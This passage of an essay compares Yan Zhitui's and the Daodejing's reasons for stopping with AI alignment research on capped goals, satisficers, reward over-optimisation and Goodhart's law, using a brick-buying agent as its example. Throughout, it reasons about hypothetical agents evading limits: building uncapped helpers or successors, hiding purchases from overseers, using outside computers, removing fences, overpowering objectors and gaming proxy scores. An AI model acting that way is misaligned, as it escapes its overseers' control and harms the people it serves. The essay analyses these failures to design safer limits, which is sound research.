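Yan's main reason for stopping is also danger. He writes that heaven, earth and the spirits hate fullness, and that only the humble and moderate avoid harm. He also appeals to sufficiency, saying that clothes are for keeping out the cold and food is for preventing hunger. In public office, he thinks a middling rank keeps an official free from embarrassment and safe from ruin, which closely matches the disgrace and danger of chapter 44. But in chapter 44, people avoid disgrace by knowing what is enough, whereas Yan thinks too low a rank can also be embarrassing, so he sets a lower limit as well as an upper one.

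Yan might not have gone higher even if it had been safe, because he also inherited a limit. A ninth-generation ancestor had told the family never to accept an office above two thousand bushels, the rank at which Shu Guang retired, and never to covet marriage with a powerful clan. Yan says he obeyed this all his life. But he did not keep to his own limit. He stayed in office after becoming Gentleman of the Palace Gate, which was already past the point at which he thought a person should retire. He explains that, as a refugee and an outsider, he was afraid of criticism and slander. He had thought about leaving but never had the chance.

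Yan's honest admission reveals a weakness in stopping because of danger. His limit was supposed to keep him safe, but when he reached it, leaving seemed riskier than staying. A person who stops only to avoid danger has no reason to stop in that situation. Yan could have argued in his defense that his limit was wrong for a refugee, but then he would have needed a new limit, and he doesn't give one.

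Yan found it easier to stop when a matter lay outside his job. In the early 580s, a dozen scholars had been arguing for several years over two ways of calculating the calendar, and the government asked his office, which dealt with legal policy, to decide between them. Yan argued that his colleagues knew less about calendars than the people they would be judging, and that the decision wasn't theirs to make anyway. Everyone agreed except one ritual officer, who was ashamed to give in. The officer interviewed the scholars and held meetings from morning to evening until winter, reached no conclusion, and had to withdraw in embarrassment. Yan tells this story to argue against a rival view, and it makes him look good. But his role gave him a clear place to stop before he started, which his rule about rank had failed to do.

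Yan argues that ambition is dangerous from what he saw himself, which is better evidence than a legend. He writes that since the wars began, more than five or ten men had seized wealth and power by luck and soon lost everything, some of them holding power in the morning and lying dead in a ditch by evening. But he counts only the ambitious men who were ruined. When the city of Jiangling fell in the winter of 554, the victors carried off well over a hundred thousand residents, including Yan. They killed the young and the weak, and between a fifth and a third of the captives died on the road. Most of those people had presumably never held high office, but this did not protect them.

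Yan didn't want his sons to apply his limits to everything. He thought an official whose job is to correct the ruler should speak up rather than ignore problems to avoid trouble, and that relatives and friends in danger should get whatever money and effort they need. He considered life worth guarding but found no fault with someone who lost it protecting his family or country. He himself would hide a desperate man of good character who came to him for shelter, and would willingly accept being put to death for it.

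## Would an AI agent that examined a limit on its goal keep it?

Yan Zhitui set himself a limit on rank and then went past it, because by then leaving looked more dangerous than staying. An engineer can try to write the limit into the goal itself, which Yan couldn't do. But even with its goal capped at 100, the agent buying bricks for the woman's garden path may keep working long after the hundredth brick arrives.

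### One more count

Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent scores 1 if the woman ends up with 100 sound bricks and 0 if she doesn't. It has counted the pile and is 99 per cent sure, so its expected score is 0.99. It now considers a recount that would catch nine mistakes out of ten. The recount is useful only because the agent can order replacements if it finds a shortage. With the recount and any order that follows, the chance of failure falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the expected score rises to 0.999.

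The first recount adds 0.009, a second of the same quality adds 0.0009, and a third adds 0.00009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if recounting has no drawback, the agent always does better by counting again than by stopping.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter, he imagined an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more from becoming surer that there are ten than from doing nothing. Recounting the paperclips is harmless in itself, but a powerful agent could also build better cameras, a warehouse of spares and a computer to check its own memory for errors. Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion".

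If each recount also takes 0.001 off the score, for the electricity and the woman's patience, the first recount is still worth making because it gains 0.009. The second would gain only 0.0009, which is less than the deduction, so the agent stops. The cap was the same in both versions, so the deduction must be what stopped the agent. An agent can even stop at 100 bricks without a cap. If every brick adds 1 to the score and getting the *n*th brick takes *n*/100 off, the 101st would add 1 but take off 1.01, so it isn't worth getting.

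The cap still helps, because it leaves the agent with at most 0.01 to gain after the first count, so a very small penalty for further work is enough to make it stop. If every extra brick scored 1, a penalty of 0.001 would hardly slow the agent down. But the penalty has to cover everything the agent might do. If it covers only the woman's electricity, the agent can run its recounts on a neighbour's computer. Foster wants agents to have resource budgets as well as resource limits for a related reason. Containers, the sealed environments in which much software now runs, can restrict what a program uses but cannot connect that use to the value of its goal.

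A deadline also helps. If only bricks in the garden by noon on Friday count, nothing the agent does after that can raise its score. Until then, however, it has the same reason to recount as it would without a deadline.

Some replies question whether AI systems would behave like this. Young, in a forum discussion in February 2026, points out that models trained for helpfulness stop without difficulty, and that the idea of a system turning into a maximiser to reduce its uncertainty has no empirical support so far. That is a fair point about current language models, which may not choose their actions by comparing expected scores, but the arithmetic still applies to any agent that does.

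In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow replies to Bostrom that if we picked an agent's desires at random, we shouldn't give better than even odds that it would choose to promote its own survival or acquire resources. He accepts that rationality still biases such an agent's choices in some ways. But the purchasing agent's desires aren't random. We know that it wants bricks and would rather be sure of them.

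### Willing to become a maximiser

A satisficer seems to avoid the problem because it isn't looking for the best plan. Suppose it accepts any plan that should bring in at least 95 bricks on average. The builder's yard offers 97, so the satisficer places the order and doesn't do a recount.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that if a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is a very easy way to reach its target level. Whatever the goal, a maximiser should do at least as well on average as a satisficer, unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser. If the good plans are complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to get a good enough result.

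One of Armstrong's readers gave an example. Sally is a satisficer who accepts anything worth at least 9 paperclips on average, and she is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5, which isn't enough for her. She therefore turns herself into a maximiser, because a maximiser would hold out for the 10 and could expect 9.

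Sally's inventor calls the case contrived. Sally could also have chosen a whole strategy in advance ("refuse the first prize") and kept to it, as another reader suggested. That would be a smaller change, because she would still be free to pick a modest strategy whenever several reached 9. A satisficer that already expects to meet its level has no need to change. The "want" in Armstrong's title therefore seems too strong, because a satisficer is willing to become a maximiser but not necessarily eager to.

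Unfortunately, an agent that is merely willing to build a maximiser may end up building one. Suppose that one in twenty of the plans it finds acceptable involves building a maximiser, and that it picks among them at random. Each choice then has a 5 per cent chance of producing a maximiser, and after a hundred choices the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent. A maximiser has no reason to turn itself back. These numbers are invented, but the weakness is real, because a threshold of 95 doesn't specify how to choose among the plans that pass it.

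A satisficer could be dangerous without changing itself. Another of Armstrong's readers, who says he raised the issue in a 2009 essay, thinks the more likely danger is that it builds a helper to gather resources and the helper keeps gathering them after the satisficer is satisfied.

An engineer could tell the satisficer never to build a maximiser, but Armstrong thinks it would be very tricky to write a rule that covers everything similar. If the agent were instead required never to let its estimate drop below the threshold, it could comply by blinding itself once it reached 95, since the estimate can't fall without new information. A better rule is to choose whichever acceptable plan takes the least effort or changes the least. But then the preference for small plans limits the agent more than the threshold does, as the effort of recounting did earlier.

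The agent's choice also depends on what the engineer caps. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million bricks yields 100 bricks on average, so it passes a threshold of 95, though the woman will almost certainly get nothing. If the engineer instead caps each possible outcome at 100 before taking the average, the same plan scores 0.0001 and the agent rejects it. One of Armstrong's readers recommended this second method, which is clearly better.

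### Two agents with a hundred bricks

Two agents might both stop at 100 bricks today for different reasons. One has a goal for which 100 is enough. The other's score rises with every brick, and it stops at 100 only because the bank blocks it from buying more. An observer who had only their purchase records couldn't tell them apart, because the records would be identical.

The first agent's limit is part of what it wants, while the second agent wants more bricks than its block allows. If both can remove their limits, only the second has a reason to do so to get more bricks. The more carefully it examines the block, the more clearly it will see how many bricks the block prevents it from getting.

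A critic of Armstrong's post compared his satisficer to an honest man modelled as wanting all the money he can get, but living under laws he can switch off whenever he likes. An agent that can ignore a limit imposed on its goal in this way will ignore it. Armstrong replied that a satisficer with the limit inside its goal is simply a maximiser with a bounded goal, and that they were arguing about words. He is right about the definitions, but whether the limit is inside the goal still matters a good deal to the woman with the bank account.

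Omohundro made the general argument about such limits earlier. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes tendencies, including a drive to improve themselves, that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have unless someone explicitly counteracted them. In the transcript of a talk on that paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he considers ways of preventing self-improvement. If designers block a system's access to its own code, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion to changing its code, it can build other agents to do the work, or add a new layer of software over the old one and change only that.

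The revulsion is inside the machine but works like the bank's block, so a limit's location doesn't settle whether it is a want or a fence. A more useful test is to offer the agent the same gain by a route the limit doesn't cover. Gongyi Xiu, the minister who loved fish, would have accepted a gift that nobody could trace, so his rule was a fence. Zihan apparently had no use for the jade however it reached him. An agent that stops ordering bricks at 100 but accepts 5,000 from a second agent it set up for the purpose has a fence, as Gongyi Xiu did.

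Even a limit that is part of an agent's goal may not last. Suppose an agent's score rises with each brick delivered up to 100, then stays flat. The agent has no reason to avoid extra bricks, just as a person who doesn't want another item may not bother to send it back. If the agent is 99 per cent sure of delivering 100 bricks itself, it would do slightly better by its own standards to hand the job to an uncapped successor that aims for thousands and is 99.9 per cent sure of delivering at least 100. It would still refuse a successor that took large risks, because an even chance of 300 bricks or none is worth only 50 to it, compared with 150 to an uncapped agent.

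The agent would defend its limit only if excess lowered its score. Armstrong's critic suggested such a goal, which scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. An agent with that goal would strictly prefer to stay as it is, because a maximiser would push the number out of that range. In the brick example, the woman could subtract a point for every brick past 110. The agent would then have a reason to refuse both extra bricks and the successor. It might still recount the pile to check that there weren't 111, so it would also need a penalty for further action.

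This matters only if agents examine their limits. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* argues that agents built on language models will reason about their goals, partly because training on hard problems teaches them to reason in general. An agent that never does so might leave a fence standing for years. That would be convenient for the woman, but she would be relying on the agent not to think about the fence.

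### Can an optimiser have a boundary?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that the problem is more fundamental, and that no system built purely on optimisation can hold a real boundary. She mainly criticises a common way of training language models, in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns from these rankings to give each answer a single score, and training then pushes the first model towards higher-scoring answers. Since accuracy, politeness and safety all go into one score, Sarma argues, any of them can be traded away. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up whenever doing so earns 101 points of user satisfaction.

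She also thinks such a system can't really stop, because an optimiser only ever picks the option that scores highest, even if that option is a refusal. A human pilot whose instruments contradict one another, by contrast, stops relying on them because continuing is impermissible.

The example about accuracy depends on satisfaction being able to reach 101 points. If the designer caps satisfaction at 10, pleasing the user can never outweigh an error that is certain to happen, but it can still outweigh a small risk of one. Suppose a more flattering answer earns the full 10 points of satisfaction and raises the chance of an error by 5 percentage points. The system loses 5 expected points of accuracy and gains 10 points of satisfaction, so it flatters. Sarma's argument holds up well on this point.

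The argument is weaker against strict rankings, in which a second goal only breaks exact ties in the first. Sarma replies that the system must at some point stop working on the first goal and turn to the second, and that this point shows how much of the first goal it will give up for the second. But a truly strict ranking has no such point, so an agent that puts certainty about the bricks first and the woman's electricity bill second will recount forever, because it can always become a little more certain. In practice, somebody will have to declare 99.9 per cent certainty good enough, and then Sarma is right that the agent is trading one goal against the other.

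Sarma also moves too quickly from how a system is trained to how it works afterwards. An engineer may choose a thermostat because it earns the most money, but the thermostat doesn't weigh money against temperature. Similarly, a training process that compares scores could produce a disposition to refuse that doesn't compare anything. Whether it does is an empirical question. Sarma cites findings that trained models agree with users' false statements and that cleverly worded prompts can get past their refusals, which suggests that many of their boundaries fail under pressure. But this evidence concerns particular systems, and she claims that the result holds for every optimiser, at any scale and date.

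Sarma's argument also sets a stricter standard than the woman needs. She only needs an agent for which nothing within reach outweighs stopping, even if it doesn't find a 101st brick impermissible. If the penalty for excess is 50 points and everything else the agent could gain adds up to 10, it will stop, and it will have no reason to change the penalty. But if the agent also has an unlimited goal, the possible gain will eventually exceed any finite penalty. That is another reason to cap all of the agent's goals, not just the number of bricks.

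### What contentment can and can't do for a machine

The sufficiency reason describes the agent with the built-in limit very well. That agent has all it wants, and examining the matter only confirms this. It doesn't have to fear loss, and it doesn't need anybody to stop it. If the agent is the kind that can know anything, it knows what is enough. (Whether contentment also requires feeling is a separate question, which Sarma sets aside for agency too.)

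The agent behind the fence can accept the same reason without changing its goal, like the woman who still wants her 100 units. By its own standards, becoming an agent that wants only 100 bricks is a bad plan, because such an agent would collect fewer. It judges the advice to want less as it would any other plan that yields fewer bricks.

People want many things at once, so they aren't usually in this position. A woman who always wants twice what she has may also want to sleep at night and see her children, and she can give up her craving because it gets in the way of both. An agent that wants only bricks has no other desire that could give it a reason to want fewer. Its designer could add one, such as a dislike of spending the woman's money, but that would change the goal, and the argument would not have persuaded the agent.

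So a designer can use the idea of sufficiency to decide what to build, but can't use it to convert an agent built differently. People are similar. Nobody in the *Daodejing* is argued into contentment, and on Duperon's reading contentment comes from years of bodily practice. For a machine, the closest equivalent would be training, which the designer carries out on the agent.

If the agent's goal were sufficiency itself, defined as closing the gap between what it has and what it wants, it could succeed without fetching any bricks. It could set its wants to zero and stop immediately, which is easier than fetching them. The servant who learns to want only his 5 units does much the same. Omohundro describes a related failure in a chess robot whose goal is to maximize its own record of games won. It doesn't need to play any chess, because it can just increase the number. His remedy is to define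 the goal by what should happen in the world, so the woman's instruction has to be about bricks in a garden rather than the agent's satisfaction.

### Could a desire not to desire hold the limit?

The sage of chapter 64 desires not to desire, and a similar desire might lead an AI agent to accept a limit on its goal when argument can't. Omohundro describes an agent, which he thinks nobody is likely to build, whose goal is for its stored goal to have the value zero for as much future time as possible. The agent would best achieve this by erasing its stored goal. This is one of three exceptions he allows to the rule that agents protect their goals. The other two are when a goal takes up too much storage, and when coming to value revenge would make an agent's threats more believable.

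This agent ends up with nothing to pursue or protect, so it would have no reason to resist if someone gave it a new goal of collecting bricks. A desire to have no desires can remove a goal, but it can't then stop the agent from being given another.

A narrower desire looks more promising. Suppose the agent behind the fence wants as many bricks as possible, but also wants not to want more than 100. If the second desire is stronger, the agent will rewrite the first. It will then have replaced the fence with a real limit, for a reason it already accepts. The man trying to give up drink hopes for the same kind of change.

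There are two difficulties. The first is that the second want has to outweigh all the bricks the agent could otherwise collect. If it is worth 1,000 points and each brick is worth one, it will outweigh the bricks in a builder's yard but not the output of a brickworks. The other difficulty is worse. The desire is about the agent's own wants, so the agent can satisfy it without giving up any bricks. It can build a helper that wants bricks without limit and then cap itself, and the helper will keep collecting them.

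To block this, the desire would have to cover whatever the agent brings about, including through helpers. But a desire not to cause more than 100 bricks to arrive is mainly about the world. It limits outcomes by counting excess as a loss, and it would work just as well if the agent had no opinion about its own desires. So a desire not to desire could hold a limit in place only with the help of an ordinary desire that could have done so alone.

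### When the level is too high

So far the number 100 has been easy to reach. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) studied what a satisficer does when it can't reach a satisfactory level in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*. Their agent repeatedly picks one of several options, which pay off with different unknown probabilities. Each time, it picks the option with the highest value of ρ(*r* − *S*), where *r* is how often the option has paid off so far, *S* is the level that counts as satisfactory, and ρ is the share of past tries that went to that option.

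Suppose the purchasing agent has placed 90 orders with one yard, which delivered sound bricks 80 per cent of the time, and 10 with another, which did so 50 per cent of the time. If the agent counts 60 per cent as satisfactory, the first yard's value is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the second's is 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.01, so it stays with the better yard. If it insists on 100 per cent, the values become 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18 and 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05. The worse yard now has the higher value because the agent has used it so little that its larger shortfall gets little weight.

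The agent therefore switches, then switches back as the second yard's share grows. If the two yards keep delivering at the same rates, it settles into sending two of every seven orders to the worse yard. It never stops looking for something better, and it does worse than a maximiser that found the better yard and stuck with it.

In simulations with eight options, Shinriki and colleagues measured regret, the total difference between the average reward of the best option and that of the options the agent chose. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs. With a level of 100 per cent, regret kept growing at a constant rate. When the agent could lower its level based on the evidence, regret was much lower.

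This is a small, clear case of harm from not knowing what is enough, and the remedy is to want less. But the model has only simple payoffs that never change, and the version that lowers its level has no mathematical guarantee. The measure of success is also regret, which compares the agent with one that always picks the best option, so lowering the level counts as an improvement because it gets the agent *more*. Contentment here is a technique for gaining more, as it is for the king who gives up his desires in order to win the world.

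An agent that examined its level by that standard would also have reason to raise a level that was too low. Shinriki and colleagues define the optimal level as halfway between the best option's average payoff and the second best's. At that level only the best option is satisfactory, so satisficing is the same as maximising. An agent that cared about regret would want to move its level there, even if it had been content with a lower one.

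Shinriki and colleagues don't explain where a level should come from, and they list this among their model's limitations. They suggest linking the level to what the agent needs to keep going, such as its supply of energy. That seems wrong for a purchasing agent, since the bricks aren't for the agent. The woman wanted 100 bricks because of the length of her path, so if she has miscounted, the agent would do better to measure the path than to base the number on its own needs.

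## Do danger and reversal still give reasons to an agent that grows more powerful?

When an agent measures the garden path, the number it gets doesn't depend on how powerful the agent is. The agent can't get such a number from the danger reason, because how much it can safely hold depends on how well it can guard what it holds.

### A limit that moves

In the earlier example, holding *x* units carried an *x* per cent chance of losing everything, and the best stopping point was 50 units. Now suppose an agent is *k* times as capable, and its better locks, faster lawyers and backup records reduce that chance to *x*/(100*k*). Its expected holding is then *x*(1 − *x*/(100*k*)), which is largest when *x* = 50*k*. An agent ten times as capable should stop at 500 units, and one a thousand times as capable at 50,000.

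At the peak, the chance of losing everything is 50 per cent whatever *k* is. A stronger agent that stops there is therefore no safer than a weaker one that does the same, because it has used all its extra strength to hold more.

Fear for its own survival doesn't restrain an agent for long as it grows more powerful. The owner who valued his life at 100 units did best to hoard nothing. If he becomes twice as capable, his best stopping point rises to 50 units, and if ten times as capable, to 450.

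So the danger reason fails the third test, much as the effort reason did. An agent can accept it and use it to work out where to stop, but that stopping point rises with the agent's power. The same calculation also gives the agent a reason to become more powerful, since its expected holding at the best stopping point is 25*k*.

### When strength attracts danger

A Daoist could reply that this calculation ignores how other people react to strength. The *Daodejing* often addresses kings, the strongest agents of its time, and it doesn't treat strength as making a king safe. Chapter 76 counts the hard and stiff among the companions of death and says that a strong army will not win. In chapter 30, on the usual reading, armed force rebounds on whoever uses it. If this is right, dividing the risk by *k* is a mistake, because a stronger agent also has more enemies.

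Suppose the threats against an agent multiply by some factor as it grows. Its best stopping point is then 50*k* divided by that factor.

| How threats grow | Best stop at *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| In step with strength | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| With the square of strength | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |

The reply works if threats grow at least as fast as strength. That depends mostly on whether the people who feel threatened can still resist effectively. Zhi Bo's conquests united the other three clans, which were strong enough together to beat him. Most kings of the Warring States were in his position, since no state could match all the others combined. Qin eventually could, and the other states failed to hold together an alliance against it. It conquered the last of them in 221 BCE. Revolts brought down its dynasty about fifteen years later, and a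 Daoist could fairly cite that as support for chapter 30. But a king of Qin who feared only rival states would have had no reason to stop conquering.

The purchasing agent starts out like Zhi Bo. If it tries to buy a brickworks, the woman will notice and the bank will freeze the account. The more it takes, the more people will want to switch it off. This gives it a reason to hold back as long as those people can find out what it is doing and act on it. An agent that could hide its purchases, or overpower everybody who might object, would be back in the first row of the table.

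A more serious problem is that an agent can make itself safer either by holding less or by weakening its rivals, and weakening them gets easier as it grows. If danger were all that mattered, Zhi Bo's mistake would have been attacking Zhao before he had dealt with Han and Wei. A designer should be very wary of giving a powerful agent danger as its only reason to stop.

### Golden handcuffs

Danger would remain a reason for restraint longer if it didn't shrink as the agent grew more powerful. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that fears this kind of lasting danger. It learns by reinforcement, meaning it receives a number called a reward after each action and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It is a version of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight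 to those with shorter programs, and updates the weights as it learns.

In the real environment, every reward lies between 0 and 1, but the designers let the agent believe that a reward could be as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has very little left to gain and believes it could lose a great deal.

Suppose *L* is 999 and the agent earns 0.95 at every step. A new scheme might permanently raise this to 1, but there is a chance *q* that it will permanently lower it to −999. On average the scheme is worth 1 − 1,000*q* per step, so the agent turns it down if *q* is above 1 in 20,000. Such a small risk deters the agent only because the possible gain is also small, and keeping that gain small is another use for a cap on the goal.

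The agent can also hand over control to a mentor, who is a person or a trusted AI system. The mentor chooses the next action when even the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, which happens here once the chance of disaster reaches 1 in 500. Mentors also take over at random times, so that the agent can learn good strategies from them without experimenting for itself. The chance of a random handover falls from one in ten at the thousandth step to one in a hundred at the millionth. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that in the long run the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time.

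Their safety theorem is about actions that nobody has taken before. They measure a moment's novelty by the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history and halts at exactly that moment, with shorter programs meaning greater novelty. "Halt at the first order above 10,000 bricks" is a short program, so that first order would be very novel. One of the environments the agent considers behaves normally until this program halts, then returns −*L* forever. Nothing in the agent's experience counts against that environment, because the program hasn't halted yet. The environment has more weight when the program is shorter.

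So if *L* is large enough, the agent's reward-seeking part will never bring about an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has done so first. The required *L* can be enormous, since it doubles with each extra bit in the event's description. The protection also weakens as mentors repeat the event, so if they place huge orders often enough, the agent may start placing them too.

This theorem applies to powerful agents too. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so no real agent could plan better from the same beliefs. A strong agent can build better locks against thieves, but it can't get a precedent for something that has never happened by planning. The theorem also implies that the agent should stop roughly where its mentors' experience ends.

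The result depends on demanding assumptions, though. The mentors have to be safe whenever they take over, even in situations the agent has created, and the agent's beliefs must give some weight to the true environment. Nobody can build the agent exactly as described, because no computer could carry out its calculations. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, but they haven't tested this. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If no mentor has ever done a job to a superhuman standard, the agent may be unable to do so either, and this limit is part of why the result still holds as the agent grows more competent.

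The danger is also imaginary, since a reward of −*L* never arrives. A clever agent might work out that its designers had planted the fear, but it couldn't be certain. Rewriting its own beliefs would also be unprecedented, so the fear seems to deter the agent from removing it. Ebtekar and Cohen are more worried that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be powerless to stop. In principle the theorem covers the first successor too, if a short program could recognise one, but a successor could look like any other code.

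### Four ways a measure can fail

The reversal reason applies even when there is no thief, real or imagined. Its closest equivalent in AI is *over-optimisation*, which means pushing a measure of success so far that the thing people wanted to measure gets worse. The link to chapter 40 is only an analogy. That chapter describes how the Dao moves, whereas over-optimisation requires a measure that stops tracking its aim, and a natural process such as a whirlwind involves no measure. The over-sharpened blade in chapter 9 is a better match, because a sharp edge is a good sign of a useful knife until someone hammers it too thin.

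The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, and people now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four ways this happens. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four. To illustrate them, suppose the woman wants a brick path that will last. The agent can't wait fifty winters to see which bricks last, so it scores each brick from a photograph.

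- **Regressional.** The score is partly luck, so the bricks with the highest scores are usually not as good as they look. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal.** The link between score and quality breaks down at the extremes. Darker bricks have usually had a hotter firing and last longer, but the very darkest sat too close to the fire and warped.
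- **Causal.** Changing the measure doesn't change the thing itself. Bricks that have survived fifty winters look worn, but the agent can't make a new brick durable by roughening it with a wire brush.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody games the measure. A seller learns how the agent scores photographs and touches them up.

Regressional error alone doesn't produce a reversal. If luck and real quality vary equally and both follow a bell curve, half of a brick's apparent advantage is real, so picking a higher-scoring brick still helps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. If a few bricks have hugely inflated scores, a thorough search will select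 those bricks.

A disappointing result doesn't show which of the four has occurred. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that each diagnosis needs evidence of the mechanism as well as the symptom.

Agents can also cause a reversal together that none would cause alone. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) models a group in which no member can push a measure past its turning point, but their combined efforts can. One agent buying 100 old bricks does no harm, but a thousand such agents might make old bricks so valuable that people start stealing them from garden walls. Each agent would then need to know what the others were buying before it could tell where to stop.

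### Where the curve turns

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, researchers at OpenAI, drew the best-known curves of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using models from the GPT-3 family. In the training method that Sarma criticises, a *reward model* scores the answers. The researchers wanted to know how far this training could go before the answers got worse. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for people. They used its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked how the large model scored the answers.

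They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting behaviour with *d*, the square root of a standard statistical measure called KL divergence. When the language model wrote *n* answers and the proxy picked the best, the true score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here α reflects how much the true score gains at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that gain. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and has lost all its gain at twice that distance. They proposed this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, the true score followed *d*(α − β log *d*). That curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

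If α is 1 and β is 1/100, the first formula becomes the formula for the hoard, *d*(1 − *d*/100), which peaks at 50. A stronger hoarder could move that peak by guarding its goods better. To check whether a stronger language model also moves its peak, Gao and colleagues compared a model with 1.2 billion parameters to one with 6 billion. The true score peaked at almost the same distance for both. But a larger reward model had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later.

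The most important difference between danger and reversal is whether they depend on the agent's power. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the stopping point depended on how well the measure matched the aim and hardly at all on the agent's strength. But they tested only two sizes of agent, which is very thin evidence. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves might break down for models that could.

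The pattern also appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well too.

### A stopping point set by doubt

An agent can't see how its true reward is changing, so it needs some other sign that the reward is about to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) identifies one for simple simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. Reversal was common but far from universal, so it is better treated as a maxim than as a law.

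They explain this geometrically, picturing the proxy and the true aim as two arrows with an angle θ between them. If θ is under 90 degrees, an agent that follows the proxy's arrow also makes progress on the true aim at first. Then it reaches a wall, the edge of what is possible in its world, and has to slide along it. Each new wall turns the agent further from the proxy's arrow, so its gains on the proxy slow, and sliding along some walls takes it away from the true aim.

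The agent should watch for slowing gains and stop once its rate of gain on the proxy falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate, where θ is the largest angle by which it thinks the proxy could be off. If θ is 30 degrees, it stops when gains have slowed to half the fastest rate. At 10 degrees it continues until they have slowed to about 17 per cent, and at zero it continues until it can gain no more.

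The rule prevented reversal in every experiment, but it reduced the reward by 10 to 44 per cent on average, depending on the environment. It also fails when an overconfident agent assumes an angle smaller than the true one, and the outcome can then be as bad as with no stopping rule.

### Findings since 2025

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the safe distance depends on *M*, the number of comparisons between answers that the reward model learned from. A larger *M* means the agent knows more about what people want. The paper writes *K* for the KL divergence, the square of *d* above. In its mathematical model, the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to the square root of whichever is smaller, *K* or log *M*. Increasing *K* much beyond log *M* adds no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

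The budget *K* grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling it means squaring that number, for example from 600 to 360,000. Aouad and colleagues tested nearly that whole range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The best true reward they could reach rose about as slowly as predicted. Their formula explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation, while a straight line fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

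Suppose an agent becomes a thousand times as capable and gathers a thousand times as many comparisons. Its budget rises by log 1,000, or about 7, however large it was before, while the hoarder's limit rises a thousandfold. This is encouraging if we want a limit that lasts. But the theorem only sets an upper bound on the gain and doesn't prove that the true reward falls beyond it. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a new language model, and they had no human participants.

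In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that, under certain conditions, pursuing almost any fixed objective about outcomes will end in catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Specifying the objective well enough to prevent this would take an impractical amount of information.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. If it moves at random, it falls over and lies there, but if it is superintelligent and pursues a randomly chosen goal, it may make the world uninhabitable. Because the risk comes from competence, they conclude that designers should limit what such an agent can do. The right limit even produces valuable results, because a moderately capable agent gets the benefits of a rough objective without triggering its worst errors.

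This is compatible with the finding that larger language models didn't over-optimise sooner. A stronger agent may have its turning point in the same place as a weaker one but be able to go much further past it. If so, knowing when to stop matters more as the agent grows more powerful.

### Who has the reason to stop?

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers had a reason to stop that the language models lacked, because only the researchers could see the true score fall. The models had only the proxy score, which kept rising.

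The same goes for an agent whose goal is the score itself. If the purchasing agent's goal is high-scoring photographs, it succeeds when it buys warped bricks that score well. Even if it understands the theory of over-optimisation and agrees that the woman will get a bad path, it has no reason to stop, because a good path was never its goal. Growing more capable makes this worse, since the agent gets better at finding bricks that photograph well.

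An agent that wants the path to last, by contrast, can accept that its score is only a sign of what it wants, and it has a reason to stop where the sign becomes unreliable. This reason is also reflectively stable, because if the agent removed its own doubt, it would go on past the turning point and damage the path, which is what it wants to avoid.

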